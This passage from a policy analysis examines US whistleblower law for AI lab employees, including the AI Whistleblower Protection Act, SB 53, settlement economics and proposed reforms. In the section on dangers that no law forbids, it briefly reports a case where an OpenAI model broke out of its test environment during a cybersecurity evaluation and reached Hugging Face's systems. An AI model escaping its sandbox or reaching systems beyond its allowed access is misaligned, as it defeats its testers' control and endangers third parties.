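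Her next job could be worth more than the lawsuit. If another lab hired her after six months on the same terms, including shares, she would lose $350,000 instead of $1.475 million. That $1.125 million difference is more than four times the highest average recovery in the table. For a specialist whose work exists at only a few companies, being able to return to the field may therefore matter more than any plausible change in her odds in court.

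Good evidence helps the employee a great deal, but she can still expect to recover less than she lost. Suppose a manager wrote that she had to be fired because of her report, and her lawyer thinks she has a 90% chance of a settlement worth three quarters of her loss. After fees, she would recover about $597,000 on average, or 40% of her loss. The lawyer's share accounts for much of the shortfall, because the lab has to pay her legal fees if she wins in court but doesn't have to if they settle.

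If she won at trial, she could recover the full $1.475 million plus fees. But only about 2% of discrimination plaintiffs won at trial, and a 2% chance of a full award would add about $21,000 to the average. She would also be foolish to pay for the trial herself, since Trevor Murray's legal fees and costs came to $1.77 million, more than her entire loss.

An arbitration clause would send her claims about reports B and C to a private arbitrator, while the Sarbanes-Oxley part of report A could stay in court. According to the Economic Policy Institute's *Comparison of outcomes of employment arbitration and litigation*, employees received an average of $328,008 in state court trials, counting losses as zero, about fourteen times the average in arbitration. Differences between the cases probably explain much of that gap, but a clause would still weaken her position in settlement talks, because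 the company would not risk a jury verdict on those claims.

### Compensation, deterrence and getting the warning heard

People want whistleblower laws to compensate employees after retaliation, stop companies from retaliating, and get somebody to deal with the danger. A law can do one of these well and the others badly.

The worked example gives little reason to think that compensation alone would deter a lab. At the top of the range for report A, the lab pays an average of $442,500 per dismissal, before its own legal costs. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold for SB 53's heavier duties, takes in that much in about eight hours. The dismissal also cancels $1.2 million in unvested shares, though the lab would probably have to offer similar shares to a replacement. If keeping the researcher meant postponing a major release by a week, dismissing her and paying compensation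 would cost much less.

Executives may fear other consequences more, such as hostile press coverage, angry colleagues, or a witness describing the company's safety tests in open court. Bad publicity was enough to make OpenAI drop its threats over vested equity. But a company can avoid some of that exposure by settling early, because the case then ends before anybody testifies.

Direct evidence on whether the law deters retaliation is poor. Modesitt cites a 2011 survey by the Ethics Resource Center in which 22% of employees who had reported misconduct said they suffered retaliation, up from 12% in 2007, even though Congress strengthened the law during that period. The recession may explain some of the rise, by making managers harsher or employees quicker to see a bad appraisal as revenge. The survey does suggest that most people who report a problem are not punished, which the lawsuits can't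 show. In a study of large corporate frauds that she also cites, 82% of employee whistleblowers said their companies had fired them, forced them out or sharply changed their duties. A researcher who tells her manager about a skipped test is probably more like the surveyed employees than the fraud whistleblowers, until her report threatens something the company badly wants.

Low win rates may further weaken deterrence by discouraging people from bringing claims. The federal courts closed 37% fewer discrimination cases in fiscal 2007 than in fiscal 1999. Clermont and Schwab found that the fall was steepest in several of the regions that a plaintiffs' lawyer named as the most hostile. They could not rule out that people had taken their claims to state courts instead. But if lawyers stop taking cases they expect to lose, employers in those regions have less to fear when they fire someone.

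Winning a retaliation claim does little to get the warning acted on, because American courts and British tribunals rule on the dismissal, not on what to do about the danger.

A warning can also bring action before the whistleblower's own claim is resolved. Work on Hanford's waste plant stopped, and the Department of Veterans Affairs withdrew its AI tool, years before the men who had criticised them got any result in their own cases. Both men had evidence that officials could check, and both reached someone with the power to act. By contrast, employees who later sued over fraud against the government said their companies had ignored most of their internal reports.

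Even a retaliation claim that settles in six months comes too late to address a danger in a model due for release next week. A temporary order under SB 53 might come sooner, but it would not by itself stop the release. The employee can, however, choose who receives her report. If she sends her test results to California's Attorney General as well as her manager, an official outside the company has them at once, and she keeps her protection under SB 53.

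In other cases the employee has to choose between legal protection and a report more likely to make the lab act. Telling a journalist might lead the lab to delay the release within days, but neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 protects a report made only to the press. A product researcher with the same test results has a harder choice. If the release breaks no law, she has no good claim whether she tells her manager, the Attorney General or a newspaper, so the law gives her no reason to choose either of the first two over the newspaper.

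## Which reforms the evidence supports

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bill before Congress, would give that product researcher a claim. It would protect people who warn a manager or an official about a serious danger from AI, whatever their job and whether or not the danger breaks a law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it on May 15, 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. One of the Democrats, Chris Coons, argued that technology companies know far more about the risks of their products than regulators, independent researchers or the public do (Senator Coons's office, 2025).

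The bill would remove some of the obstacles that have defeated whistleblowers elsewhere but leave others in place. It may also bring back an obstacle that Congress removed from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2010.

### What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would do

The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors, regardless of the size of the company or the power of its models. It defines an employer as anyone engaged in commerce who pays the person for work, so it would cover a lab researcher and also a bank clerk who reported that a lending algorithm broke federal law.

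People could report three kinds of problem:

- a violation of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI
- a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security
- a lapse in security that could let somebody steal a state-of-the-art AI system

The bill requires only a reasonable belief, so an employee who made an honest and sensible mistake would still be protected. She could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, a member of Congress, her supervisor, or a colleague she reasonably believes can investigate or fix the problem. The bill doesn't protect reports to journalists or campaign groups.

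The bill takes its procedure and burden of proof from the aviation whistleblower statute, as Sarbanes-Oxley does. The employee files a complaint with the Labor Department, which applies the contributing-factor test. If the department has not issued a final decision within 180 days, she can sue in federal court and request a jury trial.

Under the bill, an employee who wins would get her job back, double back pay with interest, compensatory damages, and her legal costs. She could not waive these rights by contract, and an arbitration clause could not keep her from using them. The bill does not displace state law, so a Californian could also bring a claim under section 1102.5.

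### Where the proposals stand in December 2026

None of the federal proposals appears to have become law. PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* page still lists the Senate bill in the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, where it has been since its introduction. The House version went to the Education and Workforce Committee, according to *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law*, by the employers' law firm Fisher Phillips.

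In June 2026 Grassley and Coons tried a faster route by proposing nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. Sayidali and colleagues call this the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. They also say the amendment extends protection to contractors, but the original bill already covers contractors.

There is no public sign that the Senate has adopted the Grassley-Coons amendment. The Congressional Record (2026) for June 24 lists one amendment from the two senators, number 6115, as "ordered to lie on the table", which in the Senate means it is available for a later vote. Senators file hundreds of amendments that never get one. The House passed its own defence bill in July (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate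 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House's text with one that only a Senate committee had passed.

The Great American AI Act, a much broader bipartisan proposal that was still a draft in August 2026, also has whistleblower provisions. Sayidali and colleagues write that all three proposals use a reasonable-belief standard, protect reports inside and outside the company, and bar pre-dispute arbitration clauses. But they praise the Great American AI Act's version only "to an extent" and consider Grassley's original bill the strongest.

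This Congress ends in early January 2027. Any bill it hasn't passed by then will lapse, and the sponsors will have to start again.

Congress does pass narrower whistleblower laws without much argument. In May 2026, with no senator objecting, the Senate approved a bill to protect contractors' staff from retaliation ordered by a federal employee (Congressional Record, 2026). The bill is not specific to AI, and it still needed the House's approval.

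### How strong the evidence is

The table grades the main reforms by the evidence for them. "Direct" means researchers measured what changed when an incentive changed. "Inference" means claims in the existing records fail, or pay too little, for a reason the reform would remove.

| Reform | Support | In the Senate bill? |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards for reports | Direct | No |
| Interim pay or reinstatement | Direct in part, otherwise inference | Only after a merit finding |
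| Covering dangers that break no law | Inference | Yes, with a flaw in the wording |
| Longer filing deadlines | Inference | Probably not |
| Damages that count lost equity | Inference | Unclear |
| Direct access to court | Inference | After 180 days |
| No forced arbitration | Inference | Yes |
| Easier proof of causation | Inference, with mixed results | Yes |
| Protection for contractors | Inference | Yes, but not for unpaid outside testers |
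| Protection for job applicants | Argument only | No |
| Investigators with technical knowledge | Argument only | No |
| Published outcomes | Argument only | No |

The direct evidence is about whether people report. No study has measured how much better whistleblowers fared afterwards because of any reform on this list.

### What rewards and cheaper job loss do to reporting

Dey and colleagues, who traced relators' careers, also tested whether larger expected rewards bring more reports. They used a natural experiment created by federal appeals courts, which have disagreed about how to read the False Claims Act. The courts' rulings have raised or lowered what relators in their regions could expect to gain from a suit. When relators stood to gain more, they filed more suits. The Justice Department also spent longer investigating the suits and joined a larger share of them, and a larger share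 settled.

This is the best available answer to the objection that generous whistleblower laws attract meritless claims. If the extra money had mainly attracted opportunists, the department would likely have joined a smaller share of the suits. The rise in settlements is weaker evidence, because a ruling that helps relators also gives companies more reason to settle, even when the claims are no stronger.

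Rewards have worked on a large scale in securities law too. By mid-2025, according to Bullock and Arnold, the SEC had awarded more than $2.2 billion to over 444 whistleblowers, an average of about $5 million each. But both programmes pay the whistleblower a share of the money the government recovers from a lawbreaker. In report C the company has broken no law, so the government would recover no money to share. Congress would have to fund rewards for such reports with public money, and an official would have to decide how much to pay for a warning about a lawful danger.

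Making job loss less costly is easier to apply to report C. In *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (2021), Heese and Pérez-Cavazos studied increases in state unemployment benefits, which partly insure workers against being fired. States raise benefits at different times, so the researchers could compare places where benefits had risen with places where they hadn't. Employees made more workplace-safety complaints to OSHA after benefits rose.

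A higher number of complaints does not by itself show that the extra ones were well founded, and a state benefit replaces only a small part of a lab researcher's pay. Still, the study suggests that some employees who know of a hazard keep quiet because they can't afford to lose their jobs, and that money in the months after a dismissal changes their decision. A larger award several years later may not have the same effect, because it comes too late to cover living expenses after the dismissal.

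### Interim pay and reinstatement

Interim relief would provide money in those first months, but the Senate bill offers little of it. The bill borrows aviation rules that let OSHA order reinstatement once it finds merit. OSHA found merit in about 1% of its determinations from fiscal 2018 to 2023. Employees without a merit finding would have to wait for a judge, a jury or a settlement.

In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a set of proposed amendments to the bill, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) recommend letting a court order temporary relief once there is reasonable cause to believe that the employer retaliated. They take the wording from California's Labor Code and note that federal mine safety law has a similar rule. The long delays in the records support this recommendation. Trevor Murray's dispute with UBS lasted fourteen years, and a researcher might drop a strong case long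 before then.

Employers can fairly object to reinstating a dismissed employee, particularly one they suspect of copying files. At an AI lab, she might have access to model weights. A judge could order the lab to keep paying her while her case is pending without restoring that access, as British tribunals can. For a researcher on $300,000 a year, twenty months of pay would cost the lab $500,000. If she then lost, the lab probably couldn't recover the money, so the judge should require more than a bare allegation before making the order.

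Interim pay would not be enough for an employee on a work visa, who can lose the right to stay in the United States along with the job. Gitau and colleagues propose work authorisation and protection from removal for up to two years, renewable while the complaint is pending. This would give a few people a reason to file a weak complaint to stay in the country, which is presumably why the proposal requires a "credible showing" of retaliation first. The proposal is supported by argument rather than data, since none of the records separates claimants by immigration status.

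### Covering dangers that no law forbids

This reform would change the product researcher's position more than any other. Without it, her chance of any payment was between zero and 15%, and her average recovery was at most $14,000. If the bill gave her the same odds and range of settlements as a safety tester using SB 53, her average would be between $9,000 and $221,000.

The reasons judges gave for rejecting claims support extending legal protection to warnings about danger. Claims over Christian Nielsen's warning about fire safety and the defence contractor's report about sludge water failed because the law covered fraud but not danger. Devin Kim's lawyers had to present a warning about biological weapons as a prediction of crime. But covering more subjects does not make the later steps of a claim easier. Federal employees can already bring claims over warnings about danger, and they won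 only 3.9% of the appeals that judges decided on the merits.

Bullock and Arnold argue that law usually lags behind new technology. The music-sharing service Napster started in 1999, when nobody was sure whether it was legal, and in 2005 the courts were still settling the legal status of its successors. Sayidali and colleagues describe a more recent case, in which an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and warned a government agency. The Senate bill probably would have, provided that the danger was specific enough and the company had not dealt with it.

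That last condition is the flaw in the wording, because it means the bill protects a report that someone failed to respond appropriately to a danger, rather than a report of the danger itself. Gitau and colleagues object that no other federal whistleblower law has this requirement, that the bill doesn't define it, and that a company could cite any response, however cosmetic, in its defence. They also say an employee would have to establish both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate. This slightly overstates her burden, because she would need only a reasonable belief in both.

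The words would do more harm to someone who reports early. Suppose a tester finds that a model gives expert help with a biological weapon. She tells her manager the same day, and the company fires her the next. Nobody had had time to respond when she spoke up, so there was no failure to respond that she could have reported. Yet lawmakers and responsible companies should want prompt internal warnings like hers. Congress could fix this by deleting the condition and protecting reports of the danger itself.

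A danger standard without that condition is vague, and employers may say it is too vague to follow, but federal judges have interpreted nearly the same words for more than three decades, and New York applies them to private companies in every industry. The vagueness also hurts employees, who have to guess whether a judge will find their warning specific enough. Bullock and Arnold accept that the bill will probably not protect people who report highly speculative fears. A company that wants to avoid liability can choose not to punish people for careful warnings, which is a small burden.

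The bill covers violations of federal law but not state law, which makes it narrower in that respect than California's general statute. Gitau and colleagues want it to cover state AI laws too. Without that change, an engineer outside California who reported that her lab was breaking the safety framework it published under SB 53 would have to rely on her own state's law for protection, unless the breach also created a substantial danger.

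### Trade secrets and dangerous information

Broad protection for disclosures could also cause harm. As LawAI points out, a law that protected every disclosure about advanced models would let a company obtain a rival's secrets by hiring one of its engineers. A public account of how a model helped design a weapon could teach someone else to do it.

The Senate bill avoids most of the risk of making sensitive information public by limiting who can receive a report. An official or a manager can look at a dangerous test result without publishing it. LawAI suggests also setting up a government office or hotline that can handle such reports securely. The bill does not create one, so an employee with sensitive results would have to choose among agencies and might pick one with no secure way to receive them.

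The limits could leave the employee who makes report C unprotected. The bill protects only "lawful" acts, and the Defend Trade Secrets Act's immunity for disclosures to the government may not apply if the danger involves no violation of law. A lab could then argue that handing over the test results was unlawful, so the bill doesn't protect the employee either. Congress could prevent this argument by extending the immunity to every confidential report that the bill protects.

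Companies might also respond by sharing less. *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD*, a legal alert about a separate proposal for the Defense Department, suggests that contractors may hesitate to show the government unfinished models if broad reporting rules and whistleblower protections apply to them. The alert gives no data to support this prediction, which concerns a reporting programme as much as a ban on retaliation, and the Senate bill would not require companies to report anything.

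Gitau and colleagues would also protect employees who go public after other channels have failed, or when a serious danger is imminent. The EU's whistleblower directive has a similar rule. Officials may ignore a warning or act too late, which is the argument for protecting public disclosure. The objection to it is stronger for AI than for most industries, because the evidence of a danger may itself be dangerous to publish. Protecting the warning but not the publication of weapon instructions or model weights would address much of that objection. There is no evidence yet on how well any such rule works.

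### Proof of causation and the freedom to dismiss

The record gives only modest support for an easier causation test. In Modesitt's sample of state cases, which mostly used stricter tests, trial judges rejected 13 of 34 claims because the employee couldn't show that the report had caused the punishment. The easier contributing-factor test would probably have sent some of those claims to a jury. But OSHA already uses that test for fraud and nuclear complaints, and it finds for the worker about as rarely as it does under the stricter test for workplace safety complaints.

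The Senate bill would also leave open the question disputed in Murray's case, how small a part a report can play in the employer's decision and still count as a contributing factor. The Second Circuit's narrower reading might apply to AI whistleblowers in New York. Congress could settle the question by writing into the bill that a factor contributes if it "tended to affect in any way" the employer's decision.

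Gitau and colleagues propose a presumption of retaliation, modelled on California's, for any punishment within 90 days of a protected report. The employer could still rebut it. Murray, Kim and Gruendel all say they lost their jobs within 90 days of a warning, so such a presumption could have helped each of them if the law had covered their reports. It would not help anyone punished after the 90 days. California's experience can't show whether the presumption works, because the Labor Commissioner's published figures stop in 2021, before it took effect.

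Employers object that such rules erode their freedom to dismiss people. Someone who expects to be fired for poor work could file a report first to protect their job. That will sometimes happen, and a 90-day presumption would make it more tempting. But the employer could still show that it would have fired the person without the report, and federal agencies won 91% of the whistleblower cases decided on that defence.

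That record suggests Congress should focus more on the employer's defence than on the first step. For example, it could require an employer to show, from records made before the report, that it was already planning the dismissal or had dismissed others for the same fault. A lab that had already documented a real problem with the employee's performance would lose nothing. This proposal rests on inference, and judges who accept weak evidence under the current rule might also accept it under the new one.

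### Deadlines, courts and arbitration

Congress should reconsider the bill's filing deadline before passing it. The bill adopts the aviation procedures, which give an employee 90 days to file a complaint with the Labor Department. Sarbanes-Oxley originally had the same limit, and late filing was one of the reasons in a third of the early rulings by Labor Department judges against employees. Congress doubled the limit to 180 days in 2010.

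The bill's much longer limits of three, six and ten years apply to the lawsuit. An employee can sue only after filing a complaint with the department and waiting 180 days, so if she misses the 90-day deadline for that complaint, the longer limits probably can't help her. Kim sued xAI 267 days after his dismissal. Under this bill, he would have needed to complain to the department almost six months earlier.

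The time limits for lawsuits are also unclear. The bill bars a suit more than six years after the retaliation "or" more than three years after the employee knew the relevant facts. Gitau and colleagues take this to mean whichever deadline is later, but the bill does not specify this. Read literally, either limit could bar the claim, so an employee who knew immediately why she was fired would have three years to sue. The bill's ten-year cap favours the later deadline, because the cap would never apply if every claim expired within six years.

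The worst problem is that some whistleblowers lose before anyone looks at the facts. A clear deadline of at least 180 days for filing a complaint would fix this at almost no cost to employers. It would not by itself raise the win rate much, because the win rate under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act didn't rise after Congress made the same change.

Letting employees go straight to court has better support, because discrimination suits in federal court settled about three times as often as fraud complaints at OSHA. Stronger cases may explain part of the gap. OSHA should remain available, since it charges nothing and many people can't afford to sue. But an employee who already has a lawyer gains little from having to wait six months for an agency that will probably dismiss her complaint.

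The bill would apply to every industry that uses AI, yet it provides no new staff for the Labor Department. OSHA's whistleblower programme accepted about 29 complaints per employee in 2025. Another 1,000 complaints a year would raise that to about 38, and everyone who files a complaint, including nuclear workers and truckers, would wait longer.

The ban on arbitration clauses is also sound, because employees who must arbitrate bring fewer claims and win smaller awards than those who can sue, though the size of the benefit is uncertain. The ban would not have helped Sarah Wynn-Williams, because Meta brought the arbitration against her and it concerned a published book, which the bill would not protect.

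### Agreements that silence people before they report

Agreements that discourage employees from speaking are much more common than extreme orders like the one against Wynn-Williams. Sayidali and colleagues identify three gaps in the bills, one of which is that the bills help only people who have already spoken. Under the bills, a lab couldn't enforce a confidentiality agreement against a whistleblower who made a protected report, but it could still ask its staff to sign one. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 report from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which found that sweeping agreements discourage reports even when no court would enforce them, because employees don't know they are unenforceable.

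Sayidali and colleagues propose a ban on agreements that impede protected reports, modelled on the SEC's Rule 21F-17. Gitau and colleagues supply wording that would cover any agreement an employee could reasonably take to forbid such a report. The GAO's finding supports the view that these agreements are a problem, but the evidence that a ban would stop them is weaker. The SEC brought a record number of cases under its rule in fiscal 2024, and Sayidali and colleagues report that companies still write such agreements.

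Larger penalties might change that. The Senate bill has no fines, so a company that retaliates pays only what it owes the employee. Gitau and colleagues propose letting the Labor Department fine such a company up to 1% of its worldwide annual revenue for each violation. For a company with revenue of $500 million, that is $5 million, more than ten times the highest average payment to the researcher in the earlier example. The proposal would also make deliberate retaliation a crime for the managers responsible. Fines on that scale seem more likely to deter a lab than damages do, but this inference rests only on the size of the sums, and nobody has tested it on whistleblower laws. A regulator that seldom imposed fines would waste the power, as the Energy Department did with its nuclear contractors.

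### Lost equity

Sayidali and colleagues find another gap in the bill, which doubles "back pay" without saying whether that includes equity. According to Gitau and colleagues, engineers at Anthropic report median pay of about $557,000 a year, of which 44% to 57% is equity. They also cite *Shah v. Skillz*, in which a California court held that stock options are not wages.

The researcher who lost $275,000 in pay and $1.2 million in unvested shares shows how much this matters.

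| How the judge treats the lost shares | Most she could claim | Share of her $1.475 million loss |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves them out | $550,000 | 37% |
| Counts them once, as other damages | $1.75 million | 119% |
| Counts them as back pay and doubles them | $2.95 million | 200% |

If she settled for half of her claim and paid her lawyer 40%, she would keep $165,000 in the first case and $885,000 in the last, which is the one Gitau and colleagues propose. A company might fairly call that a windfall, especially if the shares later fell in value. Counting the shares once would already compensate her fully and remove most of the uncertainty. For a private lab, a judge could start from the price in its most recent sale of employee shares.

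Vested shares need a separate rule, because a lab can threaten to cancel them or to exclude a former employee from the sales where she could sell them. Sayidali and colleagues suggest one sentence that names equity clawbacks as a form of retaliation. OpenAI's old exit terms are good evidence that a lab may use this threat, and the rule would not burden a company that never intended to make it.

### Outside testers, contractors and job applicants

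The remaining gap is that the bills protect only people who are paid for the work. Labs rely on outside researchers to test their models, many of whom they don't pay. A lab can cut off these researchers' access if it dislikes what they find.

A tester employed by a nonprofit could probably use the Senate bill if the nonprofit fired her for reporting a lab to a regulator, because the nonprofit is her employer. The bill would not stop the lab from ending her access, because the lab does not employ her. It also would not clearly protect her if she took the natural first step of telling the lab about the problem, because it protects internal reports only within the organisation that employs the whistleblower.

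Gitau and colleagues would protect anyone who has access to a non-public model or safety information under a written agreement with the lab. They cite a 2013 law that protects the staff of federal contractors, and *Lawson v. FMR*. Early Sarbanes-Oxley claims also support their proposal, since more than a quarter of the judges' rulings against employees rested at least partly on the employer falling outside the Act. But a lab might grant less access if it could be sued for withdrawing it. A reasonable compromise seems to be barring labs from withdrawing access because of a report, while leaving them free to enforce ordinary security rules, though this would produce disputes over why a lab had withdrawn access.

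The evidence for protecting job applicants is thinner. The bill bars employers from blacklisting former employees, but it does not stop a rival lab from rejecting one because it has read about her lawsuit. A ban on such rejections could be worth more to a safety specialist than a larger award, but it would be hard to enforce. Britain's National Health Service has such a ban, so a useful first step would be to collect data on how often applicants have used it successfully.

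### Investigators who understand AI, and published results

The bill would give AI complaints to the Labor Department, whose investigators can tell whether a trucker's brakes were faulty more easily than whether a model's safety test was adequate. OSHA found merit in a higher share of early airline safety complaints than of fraud complaints. Investigators may do better with subjects they find easier to understand, but the airline complaints may also have been stronger.

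The government is building some of the missing expertise. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that asks labs to voluntarily submit models for review before release and directs several agencies to develop classified tests of what the models can do, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Investigators could ask those agencies whether a whistleblower's belief in a danger was reasonable. They would need to decide separately whether the employer retaliated, since an employee can be wrong about a model and still have a good claim.

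Publishing outcomes would show whether the other reforms work, though it would not help any particular employee win. OSHA's public tables stop at fiscal 2023, Britain ended its series in 2021, and neither source includes what people received when they settled. A federal AI whistleblower law could require the Labor Department to publish each year how many people filed, how each complaint ended, how long it took, and settlement amounts in broad bands that hide who was paid. Companies might object that even anonymous bands reveal something when only a handful of labs exist. Combining AI complaints with those from other industries in the smallest categories would address this, but the data would be less detailed.
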